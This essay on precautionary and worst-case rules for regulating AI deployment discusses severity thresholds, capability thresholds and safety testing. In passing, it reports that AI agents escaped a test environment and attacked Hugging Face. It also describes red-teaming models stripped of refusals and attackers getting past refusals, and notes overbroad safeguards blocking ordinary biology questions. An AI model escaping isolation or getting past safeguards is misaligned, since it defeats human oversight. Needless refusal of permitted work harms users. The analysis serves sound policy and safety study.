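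Often the dispute over probability doesn't affect the decision. If every credible estimate in the example were below 1 in 1,000, an official could allow the system without knowing which estimate was right. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis wherever the uncertainty has known limits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they can't say where in that range the benefits will fall. Maximin is only needed when credible estimates lie on both sides of the break-even point, or when nobody can give a range.

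### Whether anyone can supply the probability

Defenders of a consequence-based rule argue that people usually can't measure how likely a new AI system is to cause harm. Sunstein builds on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where people can measure the chance of each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing.

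The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent opponents of restricting access to AI, discuss how to estimate its risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept probabilities based on records of similar events, as when an insurer prices car insurance, or on an exact model, as when a poker player calculates odds. They find neither useful records nor an exact model for catastrophic AI risk, so estimates of it are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

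Officials who insist on numbers may leave out dangers they cannot quantify. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Leaving a harm out of a calculation has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which is less defensible than most estimates the commission could have made.

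Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also reveal probabilities, about cars and strangers for instance, but that this doesn't make the dogs well informed. He gives more weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually at least estimate a range for a probability, such as between 1% and 5%.

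That objection partly applies to AI deployments too. An electricity company has records of storms and switch failures, so it can estimate part of the risk from an AI grid controller. It has no such record of a new system opening hundreds of switches at once. A rule-maker should therefore ask for a range of estimates for the risk before concluding that none can be given, and should expect the range for a new system to be wide.

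Uncertainty about probability is a reason to act, but it does not by itself justify maximin. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, although scientists have not agreed on its probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be grave. Governments endorsed a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which refers to "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A state can meet that standard by requiring tests or reports, without barring anything.

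### Losses that nobody can recover from

A second argument for looking at severity alone is that some losses leave no chance to recover. A gambler who goes bankrupt can't play the next round, so a good average return doesn't help. Nassim Taleb and co-authors (2014) based their case for precaution on such losses, which they call ruin, and applied it to genetically modified crops. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, they add that nobody is justified in exposing an entire system to a poorly understood danger just because existing models predict no harm.

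One form of the ruin argument relies on repetition. If an activity has probability *p* of causing ruin each time, and people carry it out *n* times independently, the chance of ruin at some point is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk that looks acceptable for one deployment can make harm nearly certain if a policy allows it repeatedly. If each deployment has an independent 0.1% chance of causing the harm, the chance of it happening at least once is about 63% over 1,000 deployments and over 99.99% over 10,000.

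Using this formula puts probability back into the decision. If the chance of ruin is one in a million each time, the total chance after 1,000 repetitions is only about 0.1%, and it takes nearly 700,000 repetitions for ruin to become more likely than not. The total also depends on whether *p* stays the same. If engineers start at 0.1% and halve the risk each time, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however long they continue.

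The repetition argument also assumes that the risks are independent, but 1,000 copies of one AI model share the same weights. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe wherever people use it. Running 1,000 copies leaves the total risk at 0.1%, since either all the copies have the flaw or none do. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when people don't know whether its true value is zero and research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They also count catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intent, as speculative. Running more copies doesn't increase such a risk in the way the formula suggests. But each new model could have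 a new flaw, so the repetition argument still partly applies over many generations of models.

The ruin argument has another form that doesn't depend on repetition. A permanent loss takes away everything that would have come later, so a fair account of its severity has to include that. This is a strong reason to treat extinction, or the collapse of a society, as worse than a proportionate number of ordinary deaths. The argument doesn't cover every large loss, since the world could eventually recover from losing $10 trillion.

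Irreversibility also gives officials a reason to delay a decision while they learn more. Sunstein proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In the invented example, suppose that a year of testing costs $1 billion and is sure to reveal whether the system would cause the disaster. A temporary restriction during testing can then be sensible if the probability of disaster is above about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the probability needed to justify a permanent ban. This calculation overstates the case for delay, since no test is certain and a year's delay may also do harm that isn't financial.

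### Those who gain and those who are exposed

The people who profit from a dangerous activity are often not the people it would harm. The philosopher Simon Caney made this point about climate change. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, the benefits of running the risk go almost entirely to those who take it, while the worst effects fall on poor countries. The legal scholar Kolt made a similar argument about AI in 2024, saying that developers are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the consequences of the harm their systems cause society.

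If the invented AI system from earlier has a 1-in-500 chance of causing the $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $20 billion, twice the benefit to society. Suppose the developer would make a $2 billion profit and has $500 billion in assets. It can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and deployment looks worthwhile to it. Making the developer liable for all the harm wouldn't change its decision, because it couldn't pay for most of that harm.

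This is a good reason for a public authority to make the decision, but a weaker reason for that authority to use maximin, because a regulator who calculated expected value for everyone affected would also refuse the system.

The moral version of the argument goes further. A regulator who adds up costs and benefits treats a risk someone chose the same as one that others imposed on them. Caney holds that when people could plausibly suffer a serious violation of their rights, others must act as if the violation were certain, provided they can avoid it without losing rights of their own. This proviso matters for AI because if barring a system would deny patients a treatment, the decision puts those patients at risk too, and the argument no longer favours only restriction.

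### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to identify the cases where maximin is reasonable. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
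3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. The first leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the second to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. A person who has no idea of the probabilities would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

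Sunstein objects that the conditions make the principle nearly trivial, since people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if doing so means giving up almost nothing. Most real disputes involve large sacrifices. He says that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so officials can't claim to care little about those gains.

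He is right about AI as a whole, but Gardiner's second condition, like Perrow's cost of alternatives, is easier to judge for a single deployment. If a system that only advises the grid's human staff would provide nearly all the benefit of the AI controller, officials give up little by refusing the controller. The principle is then not trivial, because companies do propose the more dangerous version when it is slightly cheaper.

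Some defenders read the second condition differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, officials could apply maximin even to very valuable AI systems. But the two sides usually disagree about whether a given catastrophe outweighs every possible gain, so the condition no longer helps them decide.

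Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met his conditions, and Jon Elster used maximin in 1983 to argue against nuclear power. Sunstein says that both examples now look "badly out of date". People can sincerely believe that a danger is realistic and the benefit small, and be wrong about both, so a restriction that rests on these conditions should come with a date for rechecking them.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single formula can capture precaution, and offers several practices from navigation that together match people's intuitions better. This may well be right about what precaution means, but a licensing official still needs a test that applicants can read in advance, and Gardiner's four conditions come closer to one than the navigation practices do.

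### Sunstein's catastrophe principle and his later doubts

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst-case scenarios. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits long after they have left office. And officials sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, so they have no probability to use.

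The first two concern human error, and an official could correct both by calculating expected value properly. Only the third calls for a different decision rule.

Fourteen years later he was harsher. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows four exceptions:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
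- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that its expected cost still justifies preventing it.
- Very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, a pattern that statisticians describe as a fat tail.
- Officials face uncertainty in Knight's sense and can't assign probabilities.

In the first two cases, cost-benefit analysis would already recommend prevention, so an official following maximin reaches the same answer with less analysis. Fat tails also concern probabilities, although an official may know that a tail is fat without knowing how fat. Uncertainty is therefore the only case where the argument for maximin doesn't rely on probabilities, and there Sunstein worries about rules that impose very high costs or remove the chance of a "miracle", such as a technology with enormous benefits.

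In his 2024 paper, he suggests that officials ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they lose by ruling it out. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. If two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, he would choose that one.

Officials can also give the worst case extra weight without considering it alone, as Kolt recommends for cost-benefit analysis of AI rules. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a possible basis for this. It distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from the view that people should pay more attention to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are precise, and argues that the second is a better foundation for precaution. If that is correct, a consequence-based rule can still be justified when someone produces a reliable estimate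 of the probabilities.

Even a small weight on the worst case can change the decision, though. Suppose an official in the invented example accepts the estimate of 1 in 100,000, but gives the worst case a weight of 0.1% and the ordinary expected value the remaining 99.9%. The expected value contributes about +$9.9 billion to the total and the worst case about −$10 billion, so the total is slightly negative and the official bars the system. This weight has nearly the same effect as raising the worst case's probability to 1 in 1,000, so the official ought to defend it as carefully as a probability.

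### Objections from conceivable disasters

Critics point out that almost any activity could conceivably lead to a catastrophe. For example, a spreadsheet error could set off a bank run that ends in war. Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle paralyses officials, because regulating and not regulating both carry some risk.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that no serious version of it covers every risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall answers that the version Sunstein criticizes assumes that any harm triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are usually equally dangerous. A rule with a high severity threshold excludes most activities, and requiring a credible threat excludes the spreadsheet. This reply works, but deciding whether a threat is credible involves judging how likely it is, as it does under the rules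 for chemical plants.

Pascal's mugging is a harder problem to dismiss. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. However improbable Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise a bigger one, until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Someone who wants to stop an AI project can make the same argument by imagining a large enough disaster. The economist James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), warns that people use the prospect of human extinction to shut down debate in this way, since almost any sacrifice seems justified to avoid it.

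Expected value gives some protection against overreacting to very unlikely disasters if the stakes have a limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which would justify very little expense. But some people also count everyone who might live in the future, and with ten million billion future lives at stake, the same chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Maximin gives no protection in either case, because an official following it doesn't discount the disaster for being unlikely.

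Broughel would demand empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. Demanding a solution that works is sound and would defeat most muggings, but demanding empirical evidence of the problem is too strict if it means waiting for a similar accident, since the first accident may be the catastrophe. An official could instead require a specific mechanism, with scientific support for each step. David Resnik, a philosopher whose account of precaution the encyclopedia describes, would judge a threat's plausibility by such things as its coherence, explanatory power and likeness to known cases.

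Broughel finds stringent oversight sensible when a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he considers it reasonable to restrict access by law to an AI program that would probably give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens. He and a defender of consequence-based rules would often restrict the same system, and would disagree only when nobody could show that the harm was likely.

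### The worst case of not deploying

Barring an AI system can also lead to disaster. A hospital may go without a cure, or a software company may fail to find a flaw before a hostile state does. Sunstein (2003) uses the term "system neglect" for ignoring the wider effects of regulation. Broughel's example is golden rice, a crop engineered to reduce vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European restrictions on genetically modified organisms helped delay it by up to ten years, and he says countless lives were lost as a result.

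Maximin can even require deployment. Suppose an AI system finds flaws in the software that water companies use. If the government allows the system, criminals might misuse it and kill 20,000 people. If the government bars it, an enemy might exploit a flaw that the system would have found and kill 30,000. Maximin favours allowing the system, even if the criminal attack is a hundred times more likely. If an analyst then lowers the 30,000 estimate to 15,000, maximin favours barring it. When both options have terrible worst cases, the answer depends entirely on which of two guesses about severity is higher.

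The best reply is that the dangers of waiting and of acting early are often unequal. In many historical cases of ignored warnings, such as asbestos, waiting did far more harm than acting early would have. But these cases involve old hazards, and people chose them because the warnings turned out to be right. The same record should include golden rice, where restrictions may have done harm by delaying the crop.

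Officials could also let water companies use the flaw-finding system while keeping it from the public, which would preserve most of the defence and reduce the chance of misuse. This restriction is much easier to justify by worst-case consequence than a ban, because it doesn't replace one catastrophe with another.

Broughel adds that pauses and bans might stop careful developers while rogue states and criminals carry on. This is a serious objection to restricting research worldwide, but a weaker one to restricting a particular use, because North Korea gains little if an American electricity company keeps human staff in its control room.

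He also compares prevention with resilience, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with harm. In a table of eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, he finds resilience best in four and either approach possible in the other four, and concludes that resilience should be the default. But in two of the four scenarios that favor resilience, prevention is infeasible, and in the other two the technology either can't exist or is harmless. The table gives no evidence about the scenarios that matter most to a rule-maker, where the danger is real and prevention would work.

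### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a fuller alternative, which they call resilience. It means preparing society to limit the damage from a shock and keep functioning. Because they don't trust probabilities or forecasts of what a policy will do, they prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of failures and better defences for likely targets of attack.

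They contrast this with nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build models or banning open weights. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would need increasingly harsh measures. If a few companies supplied every model, one weakness could affect thousands of products at once, just as computer worms could spread widely when most offices ran Microsoft Windows. If a model leaked anyway, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

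Critics of precaution also argue that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Defenders answer that the state may already restrict people to prevent harm to others, and that the more severe a harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify restriction. That answer is stronger when the activity endangers strangers who never agreed to it, and weaker when the only evidence for the danger is a theory that many experts reject.

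Resilience works by containing damage and recovering from it, so it works well against a blackout or a wave of fraud but poorly against an outcome that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, whereas a worst-case rule is meant for outcomes far from the median. They also accept that some of their measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

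Their objections are mostly to restricting who may have AI models. They accept regulation of particular uses, and write that governments "can and must regulate" AI where it can have highly consequential effects. They mention the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling market, which regulators introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading was thought to have contributed. A rule that limits an AI system's authority over a power grid fits their approach, because it makes the worst failure smaller and leaves the model available for other purposes.

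### Credit for safer designs

The complaint that chemical plant operators get too little credit for preventing accidents is more serious for AI, because much AI safety work, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, makes harm less likely without making the worst outcome less severe. In the invented example, reducing the probability of the worst outcome from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000 turns an expected loss of $190 billion into an expected gain of $9.9 billion, but an official following maximin still bars the system.

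The strongest reply is that a low probability of failure is hard to prove. Suppose a developer claims a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per deployment. To support the claim with 95% confidence from experience alone, it needs about 3,000 independent deployments without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. For a claim of 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. A new system has no such record, and nobody should build one by risking a catastrophe with each deployment. Testing parts separately can help, but it leaves the same doubt about combined failures as Farmer's method for reactors.

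An official has reason to be slow to give credit for safeguards that leave the worst case unchanged. But if the official never gives any, people lose the benefits of systems that are safe. A rule can reduce that loss by letting developers earn a lighter restriction through independent evidence, and by requiring more evidence when the possible harm is more severe.

### Checking whether the principle applies

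A rule-maker can check these conditions in order before letting consequence alone decide:

1. **The loss is catastrophic and largely irreversible.** If society could recover from it or compensate the victims, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is usually enough.
2. **A credible mechanism leads from the deployment to the loss.** Someone should be able to describe each step and give scientific reasons for it.
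3. **The probability is too uncertain to settle the matter.** Work out the break-even probability first. If every credible estimate is on one side of it, follow expected value.
4. **Restriction has no comparable worst case.** Include missed cures, missed defences and the possibility that more reckless people will take over the activity.
5. **A safer alternative keeps most of the benefit.** Compare the deployment with a weaker, slower or more closely supervised version, as well as with having no AI system at all.
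6. **The people exposed have not agreed to the risk and gain little from it.** This strengthens the case for restriction but can't replace the other conditions.

If a deployment fails the fourth or fifth condition, the rule-maker should look for a narrower restriction before considering a ban. A deployment that meets all six can still turn out to be harmless, so the restriction should end or come up for review when there is better evidence of how likely the harm is.

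## Setting the severity threshold and defining the worst case

If consequence alone can trigger a restriction, the rule-maker must specify how much harm is catastrophic and which accident assessors should imagine. The rule-maker must also specify how to identify the AI systems that would contribute to that accident, and which protections assessors may assume will work. A small change to any of these can change whether the rule covers a deployment.

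### How many deaths, or how much money

OpenAI uses two very different severity thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy for its most capable models, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

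| Where the threshold comes from | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's legal compliance document | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| California's frontier AI law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| Perrow's "catastrophic potential" | Hundreds of deaths, or far more lives disabled or shortened | None |
| The grid example | 1,000 deaths | None |
| OpenAI's voluntary policy | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

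A threshold of 50 deaths would cover many deployments that few people would call catastrophic risks. These could include AI systems that help fly a single airliner, control a chemical plant, or update drug doses across a large hospital chain. Most of these already have a specialist regulator. A threshold of several thousand deaths would exclude nearly all of them but still cover the regional grid controller and models that could help someone make a contagious pathogen.

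The right severity threshold depends on what the law requires of deployments that reach it. Fifty deaths is a reasonable threshold for requiring a safety plan or an incident report, because the developer of a harmless system covered by mistake would only have to do some paperwork. A ban at the same threshold would stop a great deal of useful automation. A drafter can set two thresholds, a lower one for these duties and a higher one for a licence or a ban.

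The threshold for financial damage often matters more than the threshold for deaths. In July 2024 an ordinary software error in an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of several billion dollars. If lost business counts as damage, a $1 billion threshold covers almost any AI system that can change software on many company computers, but it covers far fewer if only physical damage to property counts.

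Counting injuries as well as deaths can also change whether a case meets the threshold. A gas leak that killed ten people and permanently damaged the lungs of 300 would meet California's threshold, but wouldn't if that threshold counted only deaths.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as the dosing system's ten deaths a year in different towns. They also leave unclear what counts as one incident. Suppose criminals use one flaw in an AI payment system to steal $100,000 from each of 10,000 firms. The total is $1 billion, but the developer could call it 10,000 small incidents. A drafter can prevent this by counting together all the harm that follows from one flaw, one attacker or one release within a stated period.

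There is no agreed way to measure some serious harms, such as a manipulated election, in deaths or dollars. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its voluntary policy in 2025 because the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's compliance document does list harmful manipulation as a risk, but calls its approach to measuring it exploratory. A rule-maker who wants to cover such harms needs a separate test for them, since lowering the number of deaths required won't bring them in.

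### Which accident to assess

A rule can require analysis of the worst conceivable case or the worst credible case, or it can specify the accident to be analyzed. The United States used something close to the first approach in its environmental law but abandoned it after eight years.

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees environmental reviews, adopted a regulation for federal agencies that lacked important information about a project's effects. If an agency could not obtain the information, or could obtain it only at exorbitant cost, and still wanted to go ahead, it had to publish an analysis of the worst case and give "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence". The regulation did not define a worst case or limit how extreme a scenario agencies had to consider.

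Courts applied the requirement to very unlikely events. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, an event the Corps had considered too speculative. Another appeals court that year required a worst-case analysis of herbicide spraying on federal land, even though the agency thought the danger was small, because scientists were uncertain whether the chemicals were safe.

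An agency could never be sure its analysis was complete, because someone could always imagine a worse accident. If it analysed one tanker losing its cargo, an opponent could propose two tankers in a hurricane and sue because that case was missing. The council concluded that the requirement was producing speculation instead of information that helped with decisions.

It replaced the regulation in 1986. Under the new version, an agency had to:

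1. State what information was incomplete or unavailable.
2. Explain why the information mattered to reasonably foreseeable harm.
3. Summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist.
4. Evaluate the harm using methods that scientists generally accept.

The council's rule still counted catastrophic harm as reasonably foreseeable when its probability was low, provided that the analysis was supported by "credible scientific evidence", did not rest on "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason".

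The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. A lower court had told the Forest Service to produce a worst-case analysis of the resort's effect on a herd of mule deer if it could not get adequate information. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that the underlying statute had never required a worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to drop it. That council withdrew all its environmental review regulations in 2025, so the 1986 wording no longer binds agencies, but a drafter can still copy it.

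The 1986 wording excludes scenarios mainly because they lack evidence, whereas the planners who assessed chemical plants excluded accidents because they seemed too rare. A test based on evidence suits AI, because people often understand how a disaster could happen long before they can estimate how often it would. The spreadsheet error that starts a war is pure conjecture, but there is evidence that an AI agent could break out of a test and attack another company, since OpenAI's agents did that to the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Officials could still use the words "foreseeable" and "reason" to exclude scenarios they consider unlikely, and a strict official could have dismissed the Hugging Face scenario as conjecture a few years earlier. The rule should therefore let assessors rely on experiments and on failures of similar systems, without waiting for the accident itself.

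A drafter can leave less to judgement by writing the scenario into the rule, as the American chemical rule does with its ten-minute release. For an AI system that controls equipment, the text might tell assessors to assume that:

- the system gives the most harmful commands its permissions allow;
- every copy does so at the same moment;
- this happens in the worst season for the people who depend on the equipment;
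- the harm continues for as long as staff took to regain manual control in their latest timed drill.

None of this requires an estimate of how often the system fails. The electricity company could make its worst case less severe by giving the controller fewer switches or by training its crews to restore power faster. But a fixed scenario covers only the accidents its drafters thought of, and could miss one, as the safety studies at Toulouse did. It therefore works best as a minimum, alongside a duty to look for other scenarios that meet the 1986 test.

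### What the AI system adds

The fixed scenario works poorly for a general-purpose model, because the model's permissions do not limit what users do with its answers. Almost any such model has a conceivable path to catastrophe. A program that only corrects grammar could improve the English in a terrorist's order for laboratory equipment. If such a path were enough to trigger the restriction, the rule would cover every language model, as well as most word processors, since they also correct grammar.

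A usable rule is based on what the system lets people do that they could not already do. Developers try to assess this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards or limits on use. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each of the dangers it tracks most closely.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
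| Cyber | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

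Before OpenAI sets these levels for an ability, the danger has to meet five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** It must be possible to identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
3. **Severe.** The harm reaches the company's threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** People cannot already cause that outcome at that scale or cost, or with that level of skill, using tools that do not include frontier AI.
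5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

"Plausible" is a weak test on its own because it sets no minimum probability. OpenAI only has to be able to describe a pathway. The grammar program passes this test but fails the fourth criterion, because a terrorist could already pay a proofreader.

The second criterion is harder to defend because a danger can be real even if nobody has a test for it. In that case, OpenAI may only research it further. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its list for further research, partly because nobody can study their development fully without access to classified information. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the policy covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. A public rule shouldn't exempt a danger just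 because the developer lacks the clearance to measure it, since a government laboratory could do the test.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the test. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth compared with the model before it, the chance more than doubles after eight releases. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 keeps such gradual increases from going unnoticed. However, its policy allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

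### How dangerous a capability has to be

Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk estimates, but someone has to decide where to set them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this decision should start from a risk threshold, a limit on the combined likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend that a developer or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how an AI capability could lead to harm. The developer can then estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back within the limit.

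In an example with invented numbers, a regulator decides that a model may add no more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts believe that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. Dividing the allowed added risk among the 20 groups gives five in 100,000 for each. The model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it raises a group's chance of success from one to six in 100,000.

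If 200 groups try each year instead of 20, the threshold falls to 1.5 in 100,000. Nobody has a reliable count of such groups, and no experiment could measure a success rate that small, so the regulator would have to choose a substitute measure, such as whether beginners using the model can complete certain laboratory steps as well as trained scientists.

Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them, and they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding what to build or release. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. But they argue that choosing the acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for people to adjust it to suit a product they already want to release. They consider regulators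 the most legitimate people to set that level.

Few developers have taken the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

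Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Outsiders can see the capability at which these companies promise to act, but not why they chose it or how much risk they accept just below it.

The reviewers scored companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. The scoring also involved judgement, and some of the policies have since changed. Still, anyone can easily check that the risk tolerances are missing by reading the policies.

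### Testing with the safeguards removed

To find out how bad the worst case could be, a company has to learn what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, because testing with the safeguards on only shows how the product usually behaves.

Anthropic's 2026 models show how a model's worst case can depend on whether an assessor credits its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use, and its extra safeguards stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Fable's worst case is much smaller than Mythos's if the assessor credits those safeguards, and the same if the assessor ignores them.

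In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources, but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Significant help can therefore fall short of the threshold, which is a reason for a public rule to define the help that counts by the tasks involved and the kind of person receiving it.

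OpenAI describes a similar method. Its testers try to imitate the most capable attacker they expect:

1. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, which may require training a separate copy.
2. They choose the strongest settings and the best available supporting software.
3. They match the attacker's access. If the company plans to publish the weights, for example, they retrain the model as an attacker could.
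4. They treat the result as the least the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it.

The tests are often harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. In one biology test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model has to predict how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. OpenAI set a warning level of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.40, and a version trained to refuse far less scored 0.35. Astra also stayed below the warning level on three other tests of this kind.

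OpenAI admits these levels are hard to set, and it based most of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's scores are therefore better evidence that it does poorly on the tests than that it would do poorly at making pathogens.

### Which safeguards to credit

Once assessors know what the bare model can do, they have to decide how much protection to count. American chemical plants may count passive equipment, such as a wall. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a limit on what the system can reach. For example, a grid controller with no physical connection to half the switches cannot open those switches, however it was trained.

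Refusals, filters that block dangerous answers, account checks and human monitors each have to work at the right moment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the previous model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds other layers of protection, but a rule based on the worst case has to allow for attackers who keep trying after a refusal.

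Even isolation can fail against a model that is good at breaking into computers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the Hugging Face incident showed why OpenAI should not rely on isolated test environments alone. An assessor should count isolation as a safeguard only after people, or other AI systems, have tried hard to break it.

Giving no credit for safeguards would also cause problems, because nobody could then release a capable model. Safeguards also get in the way of ordinary work. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends Fable's users to an older model, Opus 4.8. As in the chemical regulation, a rule could require two calculations, one counting only tested physical and access limits and the other assuming every safeguard works as measured. The first would determine whether the rule applies,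 and the second could help regulators decide what conditions to attach.

### Who has to prove what

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Requiring the developer to show that it hasn't gives the developer a reason to test well, because the model faces restrictions while the answer is unclear. If a regulator instead has to prove that the model has reached the threshold, the model stays unrestricted in unclear cases and the developer benefits from testing badly.

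OpenAI has sometimes taken the second approach. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

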